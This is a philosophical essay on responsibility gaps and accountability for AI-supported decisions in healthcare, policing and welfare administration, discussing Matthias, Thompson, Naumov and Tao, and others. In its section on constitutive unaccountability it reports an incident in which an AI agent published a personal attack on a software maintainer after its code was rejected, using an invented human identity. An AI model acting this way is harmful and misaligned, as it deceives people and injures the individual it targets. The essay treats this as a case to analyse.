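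Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the movements of the people who work there. It learns by trial and error, so it must make some mistakes. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in response to that building's traffic.

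The argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she could foresee and control it well enough.
2. A system that learns in use changes in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can foresee in detail.
3. Operators often cannot make up for this by supervising the system, because it works too fast or has information that they lack.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the things the system does.

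Matthias calls these cases the responsibility gap. He expects the gap to widen because he thinks society will not give up machines that do things simpler ones cannot.

On his account, programmers lose control gradually. They can read and correct the rules in an old-fashioned expert system. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, which they cannot read the same way, so they have to test how the network behaves. If it keeps learning after the tests, its behaviour may change.

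The weak point in Matthias's argument is the inference that someone who cannot predict a particular mistake is not responsible for it. Foreseeing the general kind of harm is often enough for responsibility, as it is in negligence law. A hospital that knows how often its software misses tumours can decide whether to use it and who should check the scans. Matthias answers that knowing how often a machine goes wrong does not help, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without properly warning of the dangers.

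The remaining harms occur even though everyone gave the right warnings and took sensible precautions. Such harms also happen with machines that don't learn. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers an ordinary vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. He says nobody is responsible for this accident either. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, similarly conclude that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility, not in advanced technology.

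### When a person still decides

The argument is harder to defend for decision support, because someone is there to reject a bad output. Matthias addressed this possibility in a footnote about software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. He wrote that the "trivial solution" would be for a human expert to verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismissed this because nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available to check it.

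This is a poor description of how institutions now use such software, though it may be true of a remote clinic. NaviHealth employs physicians and care coordinators alongside nH Predict. Police departments give face-matching software to detectives they already employ. The expert whom Matthias assumed to be missing is usually present. The software's design is also often fixed by the time anyone uses it, so its error rate on similar cases should be fairly stable and can be measured.

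Matthias is partly right that supervision fails when a machine has an informational advantage over its operator, as a navigation computer has over a driver. A physician cannot match nH Predict's database, but she can examine the patient. She loses control only if she has no such independent check or no time to make one. Her employer then has to explain why it assigned her to supervise something she could not check.

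Matthias himself later placed more emphasis on companies. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### The problem of many hands

Responsibility can also seem to disappear when no machine is involved. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in such different ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together. Thompson thinks both responses distort responsibility. He prefers to ask whether each official's conduct was a cause of the result, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

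In 1996 Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing, where many people may work on one program. According to Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022), she described three further barriers to accountability: the excuse that "bugs" are unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and ownership without liability.

In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the supposedly new responsibility gap in AI is one of two older problems, either the problem of many hands or the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. This seems largely right for AI-supported decisions. Osorio's arrest involved a software company, a detective and a court that issued a warrant, and each could blame the others without claiming that the software had learned something unforeseeable.

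Pointing to others is often a bad excuse. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) examines the plea "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." An official who makes this plea assumes that a replacement would be responsible, but every replacement could make the same plea, so if it were valid, nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the result had the other sufficient acts not occurred.

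This test identifies more people, but the harm may still exceed what they can reasonably be blamed for, even together. Thompson accepts that this can happen after an oil spill or a financial crisis. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal may be an example, since many of the officials involved only processed files under rules that ministers and courts had approved.

### Naumov and Tao's theorem

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, give the problem of many hands a mathematical form. They represent a procedure as a branching tree. At each point one or more people act, their actions determine the next point, and every branch ends in yes or no. Their result depends on four definitions:

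- Someone is *individually responsible* for an outcome if, at some point on the way to it, she could have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did.
- The *responsibility gap* is the set of endings for which nobody is individually responsible.
- A *dictator* at some point in the procedure is someone who could guarantee yes from there and could also guarantee no.
- An *elected dictatorship* is a procedure in which every possible route passes through a point where somebody is a dictator.

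They define "guarantee" by working backwards. Someone can guarantee a yes at a given point if she has an action that, whatever the others do, leads either to a yes or to another point from which she can guarantee one.

Suppose three doctors vote by secret ballot on whether to follow software that recommends discharging a patient. All three vote for discharge, and the patient comes to harm at home. None of the doctors could have changed the outcome alone, because the other two votes would still have been a majority for discharge. None is therefore individually responsible, which leaves a gap in responsibility for the decision.

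The gap remains if the vote is two to one. Each doctor in the majority could have changed the result by switching her vote, given how her colleagues voted. But Naumov and Tao's definition requires that she could have guaranteed that the patient would stay, and she could not, because that depended on her colleagues' votes.

They prove that, under perfect information, a procedure has no gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. Perfect information means that everyone knows which point the procedure has reached, although people may still vote simultaneously. The easy half of the proof is that an elected dictatorship has no gap. Whoever was a dictator on the way to an outcome could have guaranteed the opposite, so she is responsible.

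For the other half, suppose that some route through the procedure never passes a dictator. If nobody on that route can guarantee anything, nobody is responsible for how it ends. Otherwise, take the first point at which somebody, say Ann, can guarantee an outcome, say yes. She is not a dictator, so she cannot also guarantee no. If Ann aims for yes from then on, and the others act so that she never gains the power to guarantee no, the procedure ends in yes. Before that point nobody could guarantee anything, and from then on nobody else could guarantee no, because Ann could always secure yes. So nobody is responsible for that yes, and the procedure has a gap.

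The hospital could close its gap by letting the head of department overrule the panel, and it may already have done so without anyone noticing. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who can decide a question herself or send it to a three-member committee. The committee members are never individually responsible, but the dean is responsible for every outcome, including the committee's, because she could have decided either way herself. Their theorem gives some support to the view that institutions should answer for decisions they delegate, but it concerns individuals who could have decided alone, and many institutions have no such person.

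By the same definitions, an officer who is free to arrest or release someone is a dictator, so there is no gap when he decides alone, whatever his software recommends. But this assumes that he knows what his choices will bring about. In an example from Naumov and Tao, Alice hides which straw is short and Bob picks one. Bob could have got the other result, but he cannot be responsible for missing it because he did not know which choice would produce it. An operator who has to accept or reject a score he cannot check is in a similar position. He controls whether there is an arrest, but he can be sure of not arresting the wrong person only if he never arrests anyone.

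When people have imperfect information, Naumov and Tao count someone as responsible only if they also knew how to prevent the outcome. The theorem then no longer holds exactly. A procedure still has no gap if every route includes someone who knows how to bring about either result, but some procedures without such a person on every route also have no gap. Naumov and Tao acknowledge that the theorem also fails if a decision has a third possible outcome besides yes and no. Real decisions often have one. For example, a doctor who is unsure about a scan can order another test.

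Their definition may not capture responsibility. They base it on the principle that a person is morally responsible for something only if he could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated in order to argue against it. He imagined people who would have been made to do something if they had not chosen to do it, and he thought they could still be responsible for their choice. The three doctors are in a comparable position. Each chose discharge for her own reasons, and the fact that her colleagues would have outvoted her does not make those reasons any better. Under Thompson's test, all three votes are causes, since each becomes necessary once one of the others is set aside. The theorem therefore establishes only that, if responsibility requires the power to guarantee the opposite result, one person must have control at some stage to ensure that somebody is always responsible.

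Naumov and Tao also study the opposite problem, in which too many people are responsible. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), they consider procedures in which people act in turn, each knowing what the others have done. If no two people can ever be responsible for the same outcome, the procedure must again be an elected dictatorship. With only two people, one must be a dictator from the start. Naumov and Tao consider shared responsibility generally undesirable because it can create a "circle of blame".

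### Arrangements in which nobody can answer

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further than Matthias. They argue that some combinations of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible, a condition they call constitutive unaccountability. In their view, no actor in these arrangements could meet the demands of accountability as Bovens defines it, so better documentation or auditing would not solve the problem.

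Their evidence is qualitative. They searched for research on AI and unaccountability, selected 15 papers, and sorted passages from them by the reason they gave for accountability failing. They did the same with 27 interviews they had conducted for a broader project. Thirteen were with technical specialists, seven with legal specialists and seven with specialists who study technology in its social setting. This produced 20 conditions, which they turned into 20 diagnostic questions. One is whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene, and another is whether the people who build or operate the system engage with the standards that apply to it.

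Nguyen and colleagues tried the questions on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents on one's own computer. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent wrote and published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of a well-known programming library, after the maintainers rejected the agent's code. The agent used an invented human identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Using the incident report, the project's documentation and a security analysis, they found 17 of the 20 conditions.

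The count of 17 conditions means less than it seems to. Three of the questions are whether the actor is a legal person, whether the AI system has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand, experience or learn from consequences. As Nguyen and colleagues understand these capacities, the answers would be no for a spam filter too. OpenClaw was also, by their own description, the most autonomous agent with a public record, so it could be expected to meet many of the conditions. One of the three conditions they did not find was automation bias, which is one of the main worries in AI-supported decisions. They explain that OpenClaw removes people from the process instead of influencing their judgment.

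It is also unclear how often accountability is truly unachievable. Nguyen and colleagues place their conditions on a scale that starts with problems existing measures can solve, such as a company that has not decided which employee is accountable. Most conditions require new rules or different incentives. Accountability is impossible in principle only at the far end, where every candidate lacks the necessary capacities. Their example is an AI system that cannot experience punishment or remorse, but this shows only that the AI system cannot answer for its actions. The person who set up the OpenClaw agent could have done so, and a rule requiring operators to register their agents might have revealed who it was. One interviewee, a computer science professor, made the similar point that someone bitten by a dog sues its owner.

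Nguyen and colleagues can reply that registration would change the arrangement, and that they claim only that effort within the existing one cannot succeed. This makes their claim easier to defend but less alarming. It also makes their diagnosis useful for identifying what has to change. They note, for example, that commercial secrecy obstructs public scrutiny but does not prevent a body with powers to demand disclosure from acting. UnitedHealth, for instance, was ordered to hand over documents about nH Predict.

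### Answering in full without being at fault

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that there need be no gap in answerability when AI agents carry out long series of actions without a person approving each one. Baum also led the earlier work on Herbert, the personnel manager.

The main example is a professor who uses an AI agent to handle her correspondence. It deals with dozens of messages an hour, so she cannot check them all without losing the benefit of using it. Instead, she can tell it in advance what it may do, what matters to her and when to consult her, then inspect its records afterwards and revise the instructions. Suppose the agent declines many small requests for meetings, each for a sensible reason, and one of her students ends up with no supervision.

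Baum and colleagues say that the student is entitled to an answer from the professor, even if the professor was careful and nobody could have foreseen the problem. Her role obliges her to guard against such harm, and she had an opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict liability. Some philosophers object that people don't have to answer for a harm if they have nothing to correct.

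The professor can answer the student without deserving blame if she can justify the agent's choices or show that she could not have known the instructions were faulty. She can also show that the harm was outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these applies, she can acknowledge the failure and apologise. The student still has a right to an answer even if the agent's workings are too obscure for the professor to reconstruct.

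Who has to answer for the harm depends on how it came about. If the professor's oversight was reasonable, she has to account for her instructions and inspections, but she is not to blame. Matthias would find nobody responsible in that case. If her oversight was negligent, because she gave poor instructions or never read the records, she has no good justification or excuse and may deserve blame. If she did her part but the software could not represent her instructions or did not follow them, the failure is technical and the software's provider has to answer for it.

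The professor may still have to answer when the failure is technical. Baum and colleagues write that "Responsibility is not a pie", meaning that two parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Even if the supplier is 60 percent responsible, the responsibility of everyone else is not limited to the remaining 40 percent. Naumov and Tao see a circle of blame in such sharing, but Baum and colleagues see only the practical problem of deciding whom to question first, and they do not say how to solve it. The two positions are compatible because answering for a decision is different from being able to guarantee its result. Each of the three doctors can fully explain her vote, although none could have guaranteed a different result. Naumov and Tao themselves say that closing the gap without dictators requires another form of responsibility.

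The analysis applies to a single person who supervises one or more agents. Baum and colleagues exclude cases where several people share the oversight or where the principal, the party the agent acts for, is an institution. This is a serious limitation for AI-supported decisions, since it leaves out UnitedHealth, the Reno police and the Dutch tax administration. It also puts employees at risk, because an employer's rules may dictate part of a person's instructions to an agent, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. An employee who alone has to answer for those instructions may become another moral crumple zone.

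The reasoning about precautions could plausibly extend to institutions, which generally have more opportunity to take them than any employee has. But an institution can give an answer only through people, and someone has to decide which ones. Thompson proposes assigning responsibility for the organisation's design. Named overseers, with enough knowledge and independence, would monitor its structure and recommend changes. If the structure later failed because they had neglected this work, everyone would know whom to blame, even if many people had contributed to the disaster. Thompson thinks this should accompany a search for past faults, and he criticises the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks for declining to assign individual blame. One of its chairmen said later that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart.

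### Filling the gap or renaming it

One could object that strict answerability does not close the responsibility gap if the gap is a shortage of people to blame. Matthias says that holding someone responsible can mean expecting her to explain herself or treating her as a fit object of resentment or praise, and he requires control for both. Baum and colleagues do not require control over the particular event before expecting someone to explain herself, but they agree that nobody deserves blame where oversight was reasonable.

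But the duty to answer, unlike blame, lets others find out whether anyone was at fault. When the professor's student loses her supervision, she cannot tell whether the professor was careful, never looked at the records, or had a faulty agent. If careful people owed no explanation, anyone could avoid giving one by claiming to have been careful. An apparent gap in blame may turn out to be ordinary negligence, but others can find that out only after somebody answers.

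This benefit disappears if the answer is a formality, as it would be if a hospital sent every injured patient the same letter about its testing and human oversight. Baum and colleagues recognise the danger of oversight that exists mainly on paper, and they say their account can make this danger visible but cannot prevent it. An answer also has limited value to someone who wants a culprit. But if everyone took reasonable care, there is no culprit, and naming one anyway would be the injustice that Matthias wanted to avoid.

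There is less disagreement about compensation. Matthias says that society already bears the cost of accidents that are no one's fault, through taxes and insurance. A legislature can impose liability without fault, as the European Union has done for defective products, so his claim that makers and operators cannot be liable for what learning machines do is too strong. Even where Nguyen and colleagues think accountability is impossible, they accept that the law can make people liable regardless of fault. Baum and colleagues say that strict answerability identifies parties from whom victims can seek compensation but does not settle who must pay.

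Compensation cannot be shared in the same way as answerability. A doctor, a hospital and a supplier can each give an injured patient a complete explanation, but she should not receive the full cost of her injury three times. The law therefore needs rules for dividing the payment among them, even if each is fully responsible.

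## The view that being open to revision is enough

Someone could hold that an AI-supported decision is accountable if contrary evidence can change it. This view looks for accountability in the decision itself, while the debate over operators, institutions and suppliers is about who should answer for the decision. On this view, whether Killinger could have shown the police anything that would have got him released matters more than who is to blame for his arrest.

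Jager always had the power to let Killinger go, so in one sense the decision could have changed at any moment, but that hardly made the arrest accountable. The thesis is more plausible if a decision counts as revisable only when someone could realistically obtain evidence that would lead the people in charge to change it if they received it.

In their work on AI agents, Baum and colleagues explain a similar idea from the philosophical theory of meaningful human control. A system "tracks" a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The theory also requires "tracing", which means that at least one person who helps to design or operate the system must understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. The revisability thesis roughly keeps the tracking condition but drops the tracing condition.

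### Output, decision and policy

Suppose a benefits office uses software that checks claimants against payroll records. The software flags Rosa, who is out of work, because a woman with the same name has a full-time job, and a caseworker stops Rosa's payments. Evidence of the mistake could change the software's output, the caseworker's decision or the office's policy. The software might remove the flag after someone enters Rosa's date of birth, the caseworker might restore her payments, or the office might stop matching people by name alone.

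Any of these can happen without the others. The flag may disappear while the payments remain stopped, because nobody looks at the closed file again. The caseworker may restore the payments but leave the flag in place, so that next month's check stops them again. The office may adopt a better matching rule for future claims and never reopen the old ones. People learn little from an institution's claim that its decisions are revisable unless it specifies which of the three can change. In Reno, the decision to hold Killinger changed within a day because of his fingerprints, but the police received no training in facial recognition for another two years.

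Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that institutions should keep records that let others review both individual decisions and the whole process, from commissioning the software to investigating its effects. They take the idea from English administrative law, in which courts examine how a public body reached a decision. A problem often starts outside the model, for example in the purpose for which an institution uses it. If Rosa's office stops payments before asking claimants for an explanation, better matching software will not change that. Cobbe and colleagues also point out that institutions sometimes fail to record such choices because nobody thinks they might matter later.

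### Evidence against a conclusion and evidence against its basis

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight, killing all 290 people on board. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) uses the case to distinguish two kinds of contrary evidence, which philosophers call defeaters. The ship's system first identified the aircraft as civilian, then as military, because the operator had forgotten to reset its range and it had picked up a different plane parked at an Iranian base. The log of commercial flights, which listed Flight 655, was a *rebutting* defeater, meaning evidence that the conclusion is false. A warning that nobody had reset the range would have been an *undercutting* defeater, because it would have removed the reason to trust the military label without showing what the aircraft was.

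The crew had some of this evidence. Someone checked the flight log, but the room was dark, the ship was turning sharply, and he confused the region's four time zones. A screen showed that the plane was climbing, whereas an attacker would have been descending, but it was far from the people tracking the plane. The decision to fire was therefore open to revision until the launch, because the crew had evidence on board that would probably have changed it.

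Rosa's case shows how much an undercutting defeater can weaken the support for a conclusion. Suppose 2 percent of claimants have an undeclared job, and the office believes that its software flags 90 percent of them but only 1 percent of everyone else. A flag is then 90 times as likely for someone with an undeclared job as for someone without one, and a flagged claimant has about a 65 percent chance of having such a job. Now the office learns that the software flags 30 percent of honest claimants who have common names, as Rosa does. For her, the ratio falls from 90 to 3, and the probability falls to about 6 percent. The office has no new evidence about Rosa's work, but it no longer has a good reason to stop her payments. In the formal definition that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp borrow, an undercutting defeater lowers the logarithm of this ratio. A rebutting defeater, such as proof that the payroll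 record belongs to the other woman, is direct evidence against the conclusion.

People affected by a decision often have rebutting evidence, such as Killinger's licence or the bank records that placed Lipps in Tennessee, while institutions and suppliers are more likely to have undercutting evidence, such as how often the alerts are false or which photograph a search used. If an appeal only lets Rosa try to prove that she is not working, the office will never hear the evidence that could help her most unless it looks for it. Undercutting evidence also tends to affect many decisions at once. If the software handles common names badly, other people will have lost their payments too.

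Buijsman and Veluwenkamp want designers to list the ways a system might fail and to show staff any evidence that it has failed in the case at hand. A system might be generally inaccurate, be used on cases unlike those it learned from, or lack relevant information. For example, an employability score based only on formal schooling will underrate someone who has taught herself to program. The official who receives the score will probably not notice the omission, so Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest letting the affected person submit the missing information.

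### Why revisability might seem to be enough

An argument for the thesis can start from fallibilism, the view that any human belief, even a well-supported one, could be false. Charles Sanders Peirce named this view in the nineteenth century, and Karl Popper made it central to his account of science. A fallibilist cannot reasonably demand that a benefits office never make mistakes, but she can demand that it find and correct them. In politics, Popper similarly wanted people to ask how institutions could keep bad rulers from doing too much damage, instead of asking who should rule. Someone might likewise think that people put too much effort into asking who is responsible for AI-supported decisions and too little into correcting them.

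Fallibilism also helps explain what is wrong with some decisions that only look revisable. Popper complained that people can explain away evidence against almost any theory by adding an assumption. Jager did something like this when he suggested that an insider at the motor vehicle department had supplied Killinger's licence. Anyone who can always find such an assumption is not open to evidence, even if he listens patiently. One safeguard is to state in advance what would change the decision.

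*Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) describes three purposes of public accountability: letting elected representatives control the government, preventing or exposing abuses of power, and helping the government to learn and become more effective. The third gives scholars of government a related reason to care about revision. Someone who cared only about learning might think that good evidence could achieve it without the burden of hearings and sanctions. The paper also reports the criticism that officials who face more and more scrutiny may get better at satisfying the people who scrutinise them without getting better at their jobs, which supports this view.

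Aviation offers the best practical evidence. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA also agreed not to fine or suspend pilots for inadvertent violations if they report them within ten days and meet other conditions.

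The scheme supports the point that learning is useful, but it also suggests that a forum with the power to punish can make decisions harder to revise, if the threat of punishment makes people hide evidence. A caseworker who expects a reprimand for every wrongly stopped payment has a reason not to look for other mistakes of that kind.

Even so, none of these sources supports the full thesis. Bovens and colleagues treat learning as only one purpose of accountability, and their definition still requires a forum and possible consequences. In politics, Popper's preferred safeguard was that citizens could dismiss their rulers, which is a consequence. The aviation scheme does not cover accidents or protect pilots who commit crimes. The FAA may still record a reporting pilot's violation, even if it imposes no penalty. An airline must compensate passengers injured on an international flight, up to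 a limit, without any proof that it was at fault. The scheme thus removes certain punishments for certain people, while investigators, regulators and courts continue to examine the industry.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp focus mainly on helping people make good decisions rather than on accountability for bad ones. The philosopher Joel Walmsley suggests that where nobody can understand how a system reached an output, it may be acceptable to give people a way to challenge the output instead. Contestability might then substitute for understanding the software, but not for every other part of accountability.

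### Four cases in which revision falls short

When a user marks a message as wanted, an email filter changes how it treats that sender and similar messages, so contrary evidence changes both its output and its model. Suppose the filter hides a job offer, and the offer expires before the applicant finds it. She can correct the filter for next time, but nobody has to tell her why it hid the message or do anything about the lost job. If being open to revision were enough, this would be an unusually accountable decision. A defender of the view could reasonably reply that it only covers decisions by people and institutions. But then accountability requires someone to hold to account, and the view was supposed to make it less important to settle who that is.

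Some harm happens before contrary evidence can arrive. AIhub says this of AI agents that delete databases or advise patients, whose wrong outputs "cannot simply be taken back". In medicine, a decision may be revisable for only a few hours. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* (Liu, 2026) describes a study of software that monitored 590,736 hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Where a doctor or nurse confirmed the software's alert within three hours, deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower. The speed of the response may not explain the whole difference, but sepsis leaves little time. Patients in septic shock or under sedation cannot challenge a decision themselves, and their families usually learn of a missed alert only after the harm. The hospital can then change its procedures for future patients.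 The families of the passengers on Flight 655 also had no decision left to reverse, though they could still receive an explanation and money. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

A revision can also come too late for some people and never be explained to them. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that scored patients' risk of sepsis. When researchers tested it at an academic medical centre, it missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis and produced alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients. It scored 0.63 on a standard measure of how well a score separates patients who have a condition from those who do not, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The reported range had been 0.76 to 0.83. The manufacturer later replaced the model, and Liu notes that this did not depend on any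 individual's challenge. American rules require a manufacturer to review whether its corrections work, as part of its own quality system and for its auditors, but it does not owe that review to a patient who complained.

The replacement of the Epic model was at least public. If a supplier instead discovered such a fault and corrected it overnight without telling anyone, the correction would help every future patient. But earlier patients would not learn that the software had contributed to their injuries, so they would have no reason to ask for compensation. If nobody had kept a copy of the old version, they might also be unable to prove what it had done.

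Finally, an institution may be willing to revise its decisions but allow no one else to start a revision. Rosa's office might respond well to any evidence its managers chose to consider, while Rosa had no way to make them consider hers. The Dutch parents, for example, could hardly demand that the tax administration act on its lawyer's 2017 memo, because they had never seen it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public needs ways to contest decisions collectively when those decisions do not serve the public interest.

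An institution that controls how its decisions are revised might use revision to avoid scrutiny. UnitedHealth's patients accuse it of doing this by paying the claims that came closest to court, but the company denies this.

### The errors that nobody appeals

Suppose Rosa's office makes 10,000 decisions in a month and gets 500 of them wrong, always to the claimant's disadvantage. Of the 500 claimants affected, 100 appeal, and the office reverses 60 of the decisions. The other 440 errors stand, 400 because nobody appealed and 40 because the appeal failed. Yet all 500 decisions were open to revision, since the office would have changed any of them if it had received the right evidence.

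The office has corrected only 12 percent of its errors, yet it could truthfully announce that 95 percent of its decisions are correct and that it reverses most of the mistakes people bring to it. Making appeals fairer would have a limited effect, because 400 errors would remain even if all 100 appeals succeeded. At the present success rate, about 417 of the 500 people would have to appeal for the office to correct half of its mistakes. The assumption that one in five people appeals is plausible, since patients or their providers appealed 18 percent of the nursing facility denials in the Medicare Advantage figures for June 2024.

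The office could do far better by learning from the appeals it receives. Suppose 45 of the 60 reversals concern people whom the software had confused with someone of the same name, and that such confusions also account for three-quarters of the 440 remaining errors. By searching its closed files for them, the office can correct 330 errors without waiting for anyone to appeal. Changing only the matching rule would prevent similar mistakes next month but leave all 440 in place. People who appeal may differ from those who don't, so the office should also check a random sample of its closed files before relying on the three-quarters estimate.

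The problem grows with the number of decisions. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* proposes the term "accountability elasticity" for how much an institution's capacity to explain, intervene and correct grows as it uses a system more. If Rosa's office made a million decisions a month with the same error rate, but could still hear only 100 appeals and reversed 60, 49,940 of its 50,000 errors would stand. Software can easily create this imbalance because it speeds up decisions much more than reviews. Doctors at the insurer Cigna reportedly used a system to deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An appeal takes far longer, and the patient has to do most of the work of starting one.

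### Revision as one condition among five

Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, gives revision a place within a larger account of responsibility. Jing is concerned with scholarship that researchers produce with generative AI. A historical report may cite only genuine sources and pass every factual check, while its main claim about causes merely repeats another scholar's view and ignores the evidence against it. Once journals and teachers treat that claim as established, Jing wants to know whether anyone is responsible for it, and proposes five conditions:

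1. Readers can tell which person, team or institution put forward the judgment and stands by it.
2. Those responsible can state their reasons, including what evidence they used and which alternatives they rejected.
3. Counterexamples can change the judgment.
4. Someone can downgrade or withdraw the conclusion while people still rely on it.
5. A person or an identifiable structure bears the consequences.

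The revisability thesis covers the third condition and perhaps the fourth. The two are distinct, because a historian may accept a counterexample while students go on reading the old edition, and Rosa's caseworker may accept that she has no job after the office has sent a fraud warning to other agencies. Her decision has then changed, but its effects continue until someone finds and corrects the copies of the warning.

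Jing's argument is conceptual and deliberately leaves aside responsibility for accidents and other harms. The consequences Jing considers include published corrections and damage to a scholar's reputation, so the argument applies only indirectly to arrests and medical care. Still, the comparison seems to strengthen the case against the thesis. A scholar can often repair a mistaken interpretation almost completely by publishing a correction. If openness to correction is not enough for responsibility in scholarship, it is unlikely to be enough where a correction cannot give someone back two weeks spent in jail. A critic could reply that Jing has only stipulated the fifth condition. Jing includes it because responsibility could otherwise be spread so thinly among the system, the platform, the authors and their institutions that nobody would have to do anything. That risk is at least as serious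 when a supplier, a detective and a city all contribute to an arrest.

### A right to have the decision changed

A defender can strengthen the thesis by requiring that contrary evidence be able to change the decision, and that the person affected be able to present that evidence and enforce the result. Stanford Law School comes close to this position. It measures an institution's actual accountability by what people can do against its decisions, such as obtain an explanation and compel a correction.

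The stronger version rules out several of the counterexamples. The applicant who lost the job offer has no enforceable right against her email filter, so the filter no longer counts as accountable. Neither does an office that lets only its own managers reopen a case. A supplier that hides its corrections also fails, as long as the right includes learning about the mistake.

But Rosa can enforce a correction only if a court, tribunal or regulator can order one. Such a body is a forum in Bovens's sense, and having to obey its order is a consequence. Cobbe and colleagues, who build on Bovens's definition, include interventions to correct a faulty process among the consequences a forum can impose, alongside legal remedies. The stronger thesis therefore describes a particular kind of accountability as Bovens defines it, rather than an alternative to it. In this kind, the affected person can start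 the proceedings, and the main consequence is that the institution has to correct its mistake.

The defender might reply that being open to evidence meant this all along. The reply has some merit, because Bovens's definition has a weakness that revisability helps to correct. A forum could question Rosa's caseworker, find his explanation inadequate and dismiss him without restoring her payments. The Dutch cabinet resigned in 2021, but many parents were still waiting in 2025 for a decision on part of their losses. People who insist on revision are right that accountability should usually do something for the person who was wronged. That does not make a forum unnecessary, because the parents needed someone to make the state act.

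Even an enforceable right leaves some cases unsolved. When a patient has died, her family cannot obtain a correction and may need compensation, which a defender of this view would have to add separately. The 400 people in Rosa's position who never appealed may not have known about their rights or had time to use them, however good those rights were.

Liu tries to cover such people by requiring institutions to respond to certain signals even if nobody complains. One could be a single grave event, such as a patient going into septic shock after the software failed to raise an alert. Others could be an error rate that crosses a preset limit, or an update that may change how well the software works. A named body would have to investigate within a set period and record its reasons, even if it does nothing. Liu holds that a system can be "fully contestable yet not answerable", because a right to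 complain does not guarantee that anyone with authority will reply. This proposal would help the 440 much more than an easier appeals form would, but it does so by adding people who must respond, which again goes beyond revisability.

### Whether a decision must be revisable to be accountable

Someone can be accountable for a decision that cannot be revised. Nobody can reverse the shooting down of Flight 655, but an inquiry could still question the ship's captain and judge his reasons. Likewise, a hospital that has retired a faulty model can no longer correct it, but its former patients can still ask why the hospital used it.

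According to Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the philosopher David Shoemaker thinks people do not have to answer for a harm if there is nothing they ought to revise about how they decided. For Shoemaker, answerability depends on the quality of a person's judgment. A harm reflects someone's judgment if she still endorses her reason for acting, or if it makes sense for her to review how she decided and make changes to prevent something similar. The standard test case, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not endorse any reason for hitting pedestrians and has no grounds to drive differently in future, so on Shoemaker's account he is not answerable for the death.

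Shoemaker also argues, as Baum and colleagues recount, that a person is answerable only if she was able to respond to the reasons against what she did and had the chance to do so in that situation. If the harm was unforeseeable, she had no such chance. Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity but replies that an earlier one is enough. The driver could check his brakes and watch his speed, and taking such precautions already responds to the reasons against hitting a child. Since he caused a kind of harm that he had a duty to guard against, he has to answer for it. Baum and colleagues apply this strict answerability to the professor with the AI agent.

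Kiener supports the reply with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who has good reason to take his children to the beach, but cannot go today, has reason to take them tomorrow or make it up to them. The driver took precautions to keep children safe, but a child has died, so the next best thing he can do is acknowledge his part in it, explain how he was driving, and assure the family that he took their child's safety seriously. Calling the death bad luck that had nothing to do with him would treat them with contempt. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof.

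A follower of Shoemaker could agree that walking away would be callous and still deny that the driver is answerable for the accident. The driver would have to answer only for the callousness, because it would reflect his judgment. But this does not fully explain what the family can ask of him. A passer-by who saw the accident could also behave callously afterwards, yet the family could not demand that she account for her brakes and her speed. They can demand this of the driver, even if his account shows that he was not at fault. This seems a good reason to side with Kiener, although he accepts an answer as brief as an acknowledgement or an apology, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

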